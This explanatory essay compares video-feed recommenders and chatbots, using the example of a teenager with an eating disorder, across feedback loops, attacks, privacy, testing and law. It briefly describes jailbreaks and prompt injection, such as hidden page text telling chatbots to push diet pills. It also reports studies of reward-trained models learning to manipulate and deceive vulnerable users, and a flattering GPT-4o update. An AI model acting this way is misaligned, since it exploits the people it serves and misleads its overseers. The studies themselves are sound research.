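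The effect did not always last. After 200 videos of skipping, some accounts started watching the topic again. In 11 of the 15 runs, they soon received significantly more videos on the topic than accounts that kept skipping. This happened in every cooking run, four of the five fitness runs and two of the five betting runs. Relapses were less common after using the button. The feed was responding to what the accounts did, as it is supposed to. But if a teenager recovering from an eating disorder has one bad evening, a system that treats it as renewed interest could make the next day harder.

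Griffiths, Hondrogiannis and Brittain (2026), in *TikTok and Eating Disorders*, point out that avoiding the "like" button is unlikely to help. In the earlier study of real users' feeds that Griffiths led, people with eating disorders were only slightly more likely than others to engage actively with dieting videos, but much more likely to receive them. This is probably because the system responds to viewing time. They suggest that clinicians tell patients about "Not Interested" and similar controls, but nobody has tested whether these controls help patients recover.

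Recommenders receive requests when people use the search bar. In *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models*, Saffari and Pierri (2026) ran accounts registered to people aged 13, 16, 19 and 40 in France, Italy and Sweden. The accounts scrolled through the feed, searched for terms related to harmful content, and then scrolled again. Between 35% and 56% of the search results were harmful. In ten of the twelve combinations of country and age, the harmful share of search results was 1.5 to 7.5 times the share in the feed just before the search. After the search, the share in the feed returned to its earlier level. Sexually suggestive content was the largest category counted as harmful, so these figures do not mean that half the results were dangerous.

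Herlihy and colleagues distinguish "pull" tasks, which a user starts, from "push" tasks, which the system starts. These are different kinds of task, but recommenders and language models can each do both. TikTok could refuse a search for extreme diets, just as a chatbot could refuse a question about them. A chatbot that sends unprompted messages, such as a daily reminder about a weight goal, acts like a feed.

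### Learning and memory

A recommender keeps training on behaviour that it helped to cause, while a released language model's parameters stay mostly the same until its maker updates them. A system's output can still change without any change to its parameters.

| What can change | Video feed | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters shared by all users | Often, as new behaviour arrives | When the company updates the model |
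| Stored information about one person | Viewing history | Saved memories and past chats, if the product uses them |
| The current session | Videos just watched or skipped | The conversation so far |

If TikTok stopped training its ranking model tonight, a teenager's feed could still fill up with diet videos tomorrow, because the model would still receive the latest viewing history as an input. Much of what looks like learning in a personal feed may be the model responding to new inputs while its parameters stay the same. Kaplan and colleagues saw large changes within 200 videos, but an outside test can't show whether the parameters changed as well.

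A chatbot with memory can form a similar loop. If it saves the teenager's target weight in January, it may bring up that target in March, and the teenager's reply gives it more to save. Its answers then depend partly on its earlier answers, just as a feed's recommendations depend partly on its earlier recommendations. For one person over several months, the difference between the chatbot and the feed is one of degree.

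Recommenders and language models still differ greatly in how users affect one another. If thousands of people linger on a new diet video tonight, the recommender may show it to thousands more tomorrow. Thousands of conversations with a language model about the same diet would not affect other users' answers until the company trained the model on them, which gives the company time to check the data first. Some companies train chatbots on users' reactions, which brings back some of the problems of optimizing for engagement.

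### Attacks

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the data from which a system learns. In a recommender, the attacker can use fake accounts to create fake behaviour. If a system estimated a video's appeal simply by its click rate, adding f fake viewers who all click would change the estimate to

estimated click rate = (real clicks + f) ÷ (real views + f)

Suppose a company's new video promoting a slimming tea has had 100 views and 5 clicks, a click rate of 5%. If 50 fake accounts view the video and click, the rate rises to 55 ÷ 150, or 37%. The same accounts would raise the rate of an established video with 100,000 views and 5,000 clicks only from 5% to 5.05%. Poisoning is therefore easiest where the system has the least data. An actual attack would be harder, because a real ranking model uses far more information than the click rate and platforms look for fake accounts.

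Kaplan and colleagues' copying technique provides some evidence that fake behaviour can change what a live system recommends. They recorded the data that the TikTok app sent while an account watched cooking videos, then sent altered versions on behalf of four new accounts that had watched nothing. All four received far more cooking videos than three untouched accounts, and their feeds were statistically indistinguishable from the original account's feed. TikTok accepted the fake viewing as real despite a security check on each message. However, the researchers changed only their own accounts' feeds and did not test whether fake viewing could affect other users' feeds.

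Engagement farming doesn't require fake accounts. Someone posts "Comment your goal weight and I'll send you my meal plan", and real people reply. The recommender then correctly learns that the post attracts replies. Removing fake accounts wouldn't help, so the platform has to change what it rewards, as X did when it introduced labels for posts that solicit replies.

The best-known attacks on chatbots happen after the model has been trained. In a jailbreak, a user words a request to get around the model's training, for example by asking for a dangerous diet as part of a story. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that the model will read on another person's behalf. For example, a recipe website could include invisible text telling chatbots to recommend its diet pills.

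| Attack | What the attacker supplies | Whose results change |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | False or planted training data | Potentially every user's |
| Engagement farming | Posts that draw reactions from real people | Those of anyone who then receives the post |
| Jailbreak | A carefully worded request | Usually the attacker's own |
| Prompt injection | Instructions hidden in a page, email or file | Those of the person using the chatbot |

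None of these attacks is entirely unique to one technology. An attacker can poison a language model by publishing text that its maker is likely to collect for training. Recommenders can also react to things that people can't see, as Facebook's advert system did with pictures too transparent to make out. This resembles prompt injection, but the pictures contained no instructions and affected only a prediction.

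The more useful distinction is between attacks on training and attacks on a single use, because attacks on training are often harder to undo. A company can often stop a prompt injection by blocking the page that contains it. After data poisoning, it has to find the false records and undo their influence on the model. By then, the model may already have affected what real users did.

### Inferred traits and memorized text

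The teenager may never tell TikTok about an eating disorder, but viewing habits can suggest one. Suppose that 2% of users have an eating disorder, and that a dieting-heavy viewing history is typical of 60% of them and 5% of everyone else. The probability that someone with such a history has an eating disorder is then

(0.02 × 0.60) ÷ (0.02 × 0.60 + 0.98 × 0.05) = about 20%

That is ten times the average risk, so the history reveals something very sensitive. But inferring that a person has the condition would be wrong for four people in five. A company that acts on the inference can harm people by exposing a condition they have or by treating them as if they had one they don't. This can happen even if the system doesn't store the label "eating disorder". Some adults in the Loughborough interviews said that dieting and fitness adverts "bombarded" them after they had engaged with material about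 eating disorders.

Language models have a different privacy problem, which is that they can reproduce passages from their training text, especially those that appeared many times. If the text included a blog post in which a teenager described treatment for anorexia under their own name, a stranger might be able to extract it with the right question, even if the teenager had never used the chatbot.

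Chatbots can also infer users' traits. Herlihy and colleagues note that a search for "books for teenagers" reveals the reader's likely age, and a long conversation reveals much more. Recommenders, like language models, can leak their training data. On a small site, a list of what buyers of one book also bought might reveal a single customer's purchases.

Both technologies therefore carry both risks, in different proportions, but the remedies differ more clearly. Deleting a user's viewing history removes most of the data a feed uses to personalize recommendations, although traces may remain in the parameters shared across users. A language model stores a memorized passage only in its parameters, so its developer has to block the output or retrain the model.

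### Testing without users

Evaluators can test a language model as soon as it has been trained. They write a fixed list of questions, run the model on them and mark the answers. They can also red-team the model by trying to provoke harmful answers. Anyone with access to the same model can repeat the test.

AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge by Artificial Analysis, is a current example. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly, including those where it admitted that it didn't know. Suppose two models each answered 60 of 100 questions correctly, but one had a hallucination rate of 60% and the other 5%. The first would give 24 wrong answers and admit ignorance 16 times, while the second would give two wrong answers and admit ignorance 38 times. Both would have the same accuracy score.

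A list of questions alone cannot produce a similar score for a recommender, because the recommender's output depends on who is using it and which items are available. Even with many items and users, it is unknown how most users would react to most items. One of the two datasets by Kovacs and colleagues combines content warnings for 306,111 works of fan fiction with about 46 million reader interactions, which cover only 0.012% of the possible pairs of readers and stories. The warnings cannot show which recommendations are right either, because one reader may want to avoid stories about death and another may be looking for them.

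Saffari and Pierri's audit shows how much work a live test takes. They ran 36 accounts through connections in three countries and collected 36,971 videos in winter and in April 2026. Two native speakers per country spent about five days each labelling a sample of 300 videos. The researchers then used a language model to label about 5,200 more, for about $50. The model's agreement with the human labels was only 0.42, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A safety feature also made the model refuse to assess 1.1% of the videos, so the audit probably missed some of the most explicit ones.

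Another team could copy every step of a recommender audit and get different results, because the videos, the users and the ranking would all have changed. A fixed language model avoids this problem, but a chatbot in everyday use avoids it only partly, since its answers may depend on saved memories, web searches and hundreds of earlier messages. Testing such a chatbot properly requires simulated or real users, which raises some of the same doubts about realism as auditing a recommender with sock-puppet accounts. Evaluators can still learn a lot from a language model by itself, whereas a ranking model without users or items produces nothing to evaluate.

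### Two European laws

The DSA's strictest duties apply to TikTok because of its size, whatever technology it uses. The EU AI Act instead bases its duties on what an AI system is for and how capable a model is. Makers of general-purpose models, including those behind most chatbots, must document them. Makers of the most capable models must also test them for large-scale risks, reduce those risks and report serious incidents.

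The division is not exact. The AI Act defines AI systems broadly enough to include recommenders, and it classes systems used to target job adverts as high-risk. It also bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities, such as those due to age, if this distorts their behaviour in a way reasonably likely to cause significant harm. That ban could apply to a feed or a chatbot. The DSA covers services that carry or store other people's information. A chatbot's own answers don't fit that description well, although a chatbot that searches the web might count as a search engine.

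The DSA gives the teenager more specific protection than the AI Act, because it requires TikTok to consider the combined effect of its feed on young people's health. The AI Act's duties for capable models focus on dangers at a much larger scale than a bad meal plan.

### American law on other people's words

In the US, the origin of the content matters more. Section 230 protects an online service from claims based on information "provided by another". In Anderson, the Third Circuit had to decide whether a recommendation fits that description. Its reasoning had three steps:

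1. Section 230 covers other people's speech, but not a company's own.
2. The Supreme Court had held in *Moody v. NetChoice* that a feed which reflects a platform's editorial judgements is the platform's own expression.
3. TikTok's recommendation of the video was therefore its own speech, and Section 230 did not block a claim based on it.

The court limited this conclusion to videos that TikTok recommended without a specific request. If Nylah had found the video through a search, TikTok might have looked more like a store of other people's material. The judges also noted TikTok had conceded that its algorithm, as the complaint described it, was just like those in the Supreme Court case. They were deciding only whether the lawsuit could continue, so they assumed the complaint was true.

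Paul Matey, the third judge on the panel, reached much of the same result with an argument that does not depend on treating a ranking as speech. He argued that Section 230 protects TikTok for hosting videos, but not for distributing and recommending videos it knew could be harmful.

The majority acknowledged that other courts disagree with it. In *Patterson v Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), the Fourth Department of New York's Appellate Division considered lawsuits over a racist mass shooting in which a gunman killed ten Black people at a Buffalo supermarket in 2022. Survivors and relatives argued that social media companies had helped radicalize him. The court held that recommending content is a form of publishing, which Section 230 protects, and also an editorial decision protected by the First Amendment, according to Cahill's *N.Y. Appellate Court Holds That Section 230 and First Amendment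 Protect Social* (2025). Both courts treated ranking as an editorial choice, but they disagreed about whether the company must answer for it.

On 23 November 2026, New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, upheld the dismissal of the Buffalo case by four votes to three, but mostly for a reason that did not settle the question for the state. As Goldman (2026) explains in *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting*, the majority issued an unsigned opinion of only six paragraphs. It rejected the claims against Meta, Alphabet and Reddit because the shooting was not "a natural and foreseeable consequence" of how they had designed their platforms. The majority found the gunman's own actions so extraordinary that they broke the chain of causation.

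The majority did apply Section 230 to Discord, 4chan and Amazon, which owns the streaming service Twitch. The plaintiffs had called these services addictive without identifying the features that made them so.

The three dissenting judges would have let the case against the larger platforms go forward. Judge Jenny Rivera, who wrote for them, noted that the gunman had called himself an online "addict" in his diary (Peltz, 2026, *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting*). Judge Caitlin Halligan voted with the majority on causation but agreed with the dissenters that the plaintiffs had adequately alleged a defective, addictive design. Four of the seven judges therefore accepted that part of the claim.

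In a footnote, the majority limited its ruling to a case in which the features had allegedly harmed the gunman, not the people who sued. The teenager with the video feed would be suing over a direct injury, an eating disorder. Halligan wrote that she had "little doubt" that a plaintiff could sufficiently connect a platform's design with harm to young users' mental health. The teenager would still have to prove that connection, and the evidence that TikTok worsens eating disorders over the long term is limited.

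Companies may also find it harder to end such cases early. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, another federal appeals court, ruled that Section 230 is a defence against liability, not an immunity from being sued. Masnick (2026) criticizes the ruling in *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered*, arguing that early dismissal is the law's main benefit.

A chatbot's maker has a weaker claim to Section 230's protection than a company that recommends other people's posts. Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict* reports that Meta challenged the Los Angeles verdict by arguing that the plaintiff had been addicted to other people's content and not to the platform itself. That argument is harder to make when a chatbot writes a teenager's meal plan, because no other person wrote it. Section 230 treats anyone "responsible, in whole or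 in part," for creating or developing information as its provider, which seems to describe a company whose model composes an answer. The company might have a better argument if the chatbot had only quoted a diet from someone's website.

Even without Section 230, the teenager would have to show that the plan caused the injury and that the company could have foreseen it. This may be easier to show than in the Buffalo case, because the chatbot wrote the plan for a 15-year-old who had stated their age, height and weight. The Third Circuit's approach can treat both an unrequested video and a chatbot's answer as the company's own speech. The Appellate Division's approach would protect the company for recommending a dangerous diet video, but probably not for generating the same advice.

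## Systems that combine recommenders and language models

Recommenders and language models are merging. X uses a language model to label posts, and Mark Zuckerberg told investors that Meta was working on merging language models with the recommenders behind Facebook, Instagram, Threads and its adverts, as Bekavac and Mayer note. Companies combine the two in four main ways. A language model can label items for a ranking model. A recommender can generate its next item much as a language model generates its next word. A chatbot can make the recommendations itself. A system can also learn to create whatever people respond to, as when feeds fill with generated videos or companies train chatbots on users' approval.

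### Labels from a language model

In X's 2025 code, xAI's language model Grok supplies the labels for the filters on gore, adult content, spam and violence. Its 13 annotations also cover a post's topic, its political inclination, whether it is low quality, and its "slop score". Some annotations go into the ranking model or adjust the final score. The filters and the whole annotation layer are off by default.

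The code doesn't define "slop", "spam" or "low quality", because Grok makes those judgements and the rest of the system receives only the results. A label's name is weak evidence of what the label covers. Bekavac and Mayer cite the "safety blocklist" of Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, which included the websites of the *New York Times*, the BBC and the Associated Press.

A wrong label can do more damage than a wrong prediction by a ranking model, because X stores Grok's annotations for a post and reuses them, while the ranking model makes a separate prediction for each viewer. If Grok mislabels a post about recovering from self-harm as violent, the filter could remove it from every For You feed. Nobody would then see the post there, so the log would contain no likes or replies that might reveal the mistake.

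Mistakes can also affect some groups more than others. Suppose the model wrongly marks 1% of posts in standard English as spam, but 4% of posts in a dialect that makes up a tenth of all posts. The overall error rate is only 1.3%, even though speakers of the dialect lose posts at four times the rate of other users.

According to a comment in the code, X uses the political label only for metrics, and Bekavac and Mayer found no filter or ranking model that used it. But if X turns on a logging switch, the system records how many left-wing, right-wing and neutral posts it served, along with the viewer's ID. Those records could reveal a person's political interests, and the code can't show whether X uses them elsewhere, for instance in advertising.

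Engineers can test this layer without users, as they would test a language model. They can have people label several thousand posts, run the model on the same posts and compare error rates between groups of authors. Outsiders have a harder task because a sock-puppet audit records the posts that appear but not the ones a filter removed. Even with access to Grok, an auditor who reran it on an old post might get a different label. The auditor would need the stored label and the instructions X gave the model to explain why a post disappeared last month.

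X's newer code includes a labelling service called Grox. In *excluded to reduce gameability*, the blogger onyxdigital describes how Grox handles spam in replies. A language model proposes a list of spam replies, and fixed rules then confirm or discard each one. Confirmed replies get a ranking score of zero and a safety label. The rules make false positives less likely, but they can't catch spam that the language model missed.

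### How a caption can hide a harm

Herlihy and colleagues at Pinterest developed a taxonomy of harms for recommenders that use generative models. It extends two familiar categories, representational harm and poor quality of service, and adds three kinds of "semantic misalignment", which are mismatches between the input, the company's instructions and the tendencies the model learned in training.

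| Harm | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Representational harm | The output demeans a group or replaces one identity with another | A search for "bi pride" outfits returns gay pride shirts |
| Poor quality of service | The system ignores a trait that the user mentioned for a reason | A search for "outfits for women 50+" leads to suggestions that ignore age |
| Sanitization | A harmful input gets a positive description | An upbeat caption leaves out used syringes |
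| Hallucination | The output makes claims that the input doesn't support | A description calls a toy safe for babies without evidence |
| Superfluous or disingenuous social language | The output stresses a trait that it would leave out for other people | A caption calls one group of women "diverse" but doesn't mention another group's skin tone |

Sanitization is the least obvious of these, because a well-meant instruction can cause it. The researchers asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to caption a photo of a littered outdoor area. With a plain instruction, the caption mentioned discarded bottles, used syringes and trash. When they added an instruction to use a positive, uplifting tone where possible, the new caption left out the syringes and included a call to "join the movement for a cleaner, healthier planet".

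A safety filter that checks only the caption will not flag the photo, and the recommender may treat it as a cheerful post about the environment. The same instruction changed a caption about a person who looked "thoughtful or stressed" to "Taking a moment to breathe and reflect." A safeguard against runs of sad posts could miss that image if it relied on the caption.

Evaluators therefore have to check the image and the caption together. A toxicity test, which companies commonly run on chatbot answers, would score the sanitized caption better than the accurate one. The examples don't show how often sanitization happens, but a platform could measure this by captioning a few thousand labelled images with and without the positive instruction. Suppose its filter catches 90% of harmful images from plain captions. If the instruction removes the harmful detail from half of those captions, the filter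 will catch only 45%.

Herlihy and colleagues recommend screening inputs before they reach the model, letting the model decline unsuitable tasks, and keeping an older, non-generative system as a fallback. Adding more prohibitions can make results worse. For example, GPT-4o dropped the reference to age from the query about women over 50 because the researchers had told it never to mention sensitive attributes.

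### Recommending the next item as a token

Some recommenders now predict the next video much as a language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). Their vocabulary must be far smaller than a list of every video, so they represent each video as a semantic ID, which is a short sequence of codes. Similar videos share some of these codes.

OneRec, a system that the Chinese company Kuaishou uses for short videos, works roughly as follows:

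1. **Describe the video.** Neural networks turn its content, along with information about which videos the same people watch, into an embedding.
2. **Choose the first code.** The system compares the embedding with a numbered list of standard embeddings. The number of the closest one becomes the first code.
3. **Encode the remainder.** It subtracts the standard embedding and matches what is left against a second list, then a third. For example, if a video is at (0.93, 0.22) and the closest standard embedding is (0.90, 0.10), the second code has to describe the remaining (0.03, 0.12).
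4. **Generate.** A model takes in a person's viewing history and generates the codes of videos to show next, one code at a time.
5. **Adjust.** A second model predicts how the person would respond to the generated recommendations, and reinforcement learning makes the better ones more likely.

The probability of generating a particular video is

P(video) = P(first code) × P(second code, given the first) × P(third code, given the first two)

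If these are 20%, 10% and 50%, the probability is 1%.

Kuaishou reported in 2025 that OneRec handled about a quarter of its requests and increased time spent by 0.54% in the main app and 1.24% in a lighter version. These gains in engagement don't show whether viewers were better off.

This design can generate an ID that belongs to no video. Three codes with 8,192 options each allow about 550 billion IDs, so on a platform with 100 million videos, only about one ID in 5,500 would be in use. The system has to block or discard the rest. This is a kind of hallucination, but a fairly harmless one because a lookup can detect it.

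Shared codes could cause subtler problems. If healthy recipes and extreme diets share their first two codes, a person who watches the recipes also becomes more likely to be shown the diets. A new video gets its codes before anyone has watched it, which helps unknown creators find an audience but could also help a harmful video spread before anyone reports it. Deleting the video doesn't change the model's parameters, so the system could recommend a close copy with the same codes to the same people. Systems that use ordinary embeddings can have similar problems.

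The usual tests of a recommender still work on a generative one. Engineers can measure recall on a hidden part of the log and run A/B tests, and auditors can use sock puppets, because none of these methods depends on how the system chooses videos. Engineers can also check how often harmful and harmless videos share codes. However, reading the source code is less informative. X's published weights show how much each action counts, whereas a generative recommender may have learned such trade-offs in its parameters during training.

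### What X took from Grok

X adapted its current ranking model from Grok-1, but the model only predicts users' actions and doesn't generate posts or their IDs. According to X, the system looks up a post's embedding by running the post's ID through several hash functions, fixed formulas that convert the ID into positions in a table. Unlike semantic IDs, these positions carry no information about the post's content.

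X's recommender is harder to inspect without hand-designed features. In *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher at the German media institute Leibniz-HBI, argues that political biases no longer have to appear in the code, because they can be built into the trained model. He believes X's model has learned to favour populist and right-wing posts because their anger attracts reactions.

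That is plausible but untested. Wiedemann was writing in January 2026, before X published its ranking weights. The weights show how much a reply counts, but not whether the model predicts more replies to angry posts. X could test this by giving its live model pairs of posts that make the same point, one calmly and one angrily, and comparing the predictions. It could repeat the test with left-wing and right-wing posts.

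### Chatbots that recommend

A chatbot's restaurant recommendations may depend on details unrelated to food. A 2022 study by Tianshu Shen and colleagues linked names associated with the Black community to cheaper restaurant recommendations from a language model. Herlihy and colleagues report that the model in that study was also more likely to suggest casinos and dive bars to people it associated with homosexuality. Shen and colleagues found that they could remove such biases, with little loss of accuracy, by hiding names and other details that did not express a preference.

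The Pinterest researchers found similar assumptions in GPT-4o. When asked for fashion products for a 25-year-old trader at the investment firm Citadel, it suggested men's items, including a watch. Its travel tips for "Ali" included checking that his passport would be valid for six months and telling his bank about the trip to avoid "freezing" of his accounts, while it advised "Michael" to organize his documents and avoid "access issues".

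These examples are suggestive, but each comes from a single answer, and a chatbot can word its advice differently each time. The researchers also thought GPT-4o had inferred people's politics when it recommended autobiographies, but its list for a 55-year-old farmer from Oklahoma included both Ronald Reagan and Jane Fonda, a prominent left-wing activist.

Repeating the test would separate bias from chance. Suppose a chatbot recommends an expensive restaurant half the time, whatever the person's name. If an evaluator asks once for each of two names, there is a 50% chance that the answers will differ in price. If the evaluator asks 400 times for each name, the shares of expensive recommendations will usually be within about seven percentage points of each other, so a gap of 20 points would be strong evidence of bias. Testing a chatbot this way is much easier than testing a feed, because the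 evaluator can keep everything but the name the same. Newer models may do better than GPT-4o, and anyone can test them with the same questions.

Evaluators can also shuffle the list of candidates, because language models sometimes favour items because of their position. They can check whether the recommended items exist and meet every condition. If someone asks for a cheap vegan restaurant with wheelchair access and none exists, a chatbot may invent one or ignore a condition without saying so.

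Bias is harder to find when a language model adds search queries that the user doesn't see. For the search "food for tall women", GPT-4o produced extra queries that included diets for "maintaining healthy weight", though the search hadn't mentioned weight. A platform could use these hidden queries to find posts. If the user then watched a dieting video, the log would record an interest that the language model had helped to create. Tests of the chatbot's answers wouldn't detect this, so the platform would have to record the hidden queries and track their effect on later recommendations.

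### Feeds of generated content

In September 2025, Meta launched Vibes, a feed of AI-generated videos, and OpenAI launched an app for sharing videos made with its Sora model. In a feed like this, the recommender is no longer limited to videos that somebody has already made.

Suppose each video on a subject has a 1% chance of being one that a particular viewer can't stop watching. If people have made ten videos on the subject, the chance that at least one will have this effect is about 10%. If a generator makes 1,000 sufficiently different versions, at least one is almost certain to have it. A system that generated videos and learned from viewing time could keep producing versions of whatever held that person's attention, including videos about self-harm.

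If a video is generated in 1,000 versions, moderators who delete one leave the other 999. Measures that count each item separately also become less useful. If each version reaches 20 different people, each looks obscure, although 20,000 people have seen nearly the same video. Platforms would need to group close copies before counting exposure. Methods that record what people see, such as data donation, still work, but auditors have to save the videos themselves because a generated one might never appear again.

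Ranking could make the problem worse. According to a review cited by Herlihy and colleagues, retrieval systems may rank text written by language models above text written by people. X's "slop score" suggests that the company wants to identify some kinds of low-quality content, but without a definition, outsiders can't tell whether the score covers generated posts.

### Chatbots trained on approval

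Training a chatbot on users' ratings has much the same flaw as training a feed on engagement, because people may approve of an answer that harms them. In 2024, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train language models on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned manipulative or deceptive behaviour when it earned better ratings. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while treating everyone else normally. Additional safety training helped in some cases but made the manipulation subtler in others.

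Random testing can easily miss behaviour like this. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a sample of 100 conversations has a 13% chance of including none of them, and the average would still look safe in a larger sample. Evaluators have to write test conversations for people likely to be vulnerable, such as someone who wants encouragement to stop taking medication.

These users were simulated, but OpenAI soon had a similar problem with real ones. In April 2025, it withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had been limiting flattery. The update had done well in offline evaluations and in A/B tests with a small number of users. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test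 for flattery in its release process and launched the update anyway.

The A/B test had the same weakness as a test of a feed that measures only engagement, because users' approval was part of the problem. Later that year, Myra Cheng and colleagues reported that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In experiments with about 1,600 participants, flattering answers about personal conflicts made people more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Participants still rated those answers higher and were more willing to use the model again.

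A company can test a chatbot for flattery without involving users by giving it a fixed set of questions. For example, it can describe the same argument from each person's side and check whether the chatbot tells both that they are right. To find out whether months of agreeable answers make people more dependent on a chatbot or damage their relationships, the company would need to run a long-term holdout like those used for feeds and measure outcomes other than ratings and return visits.
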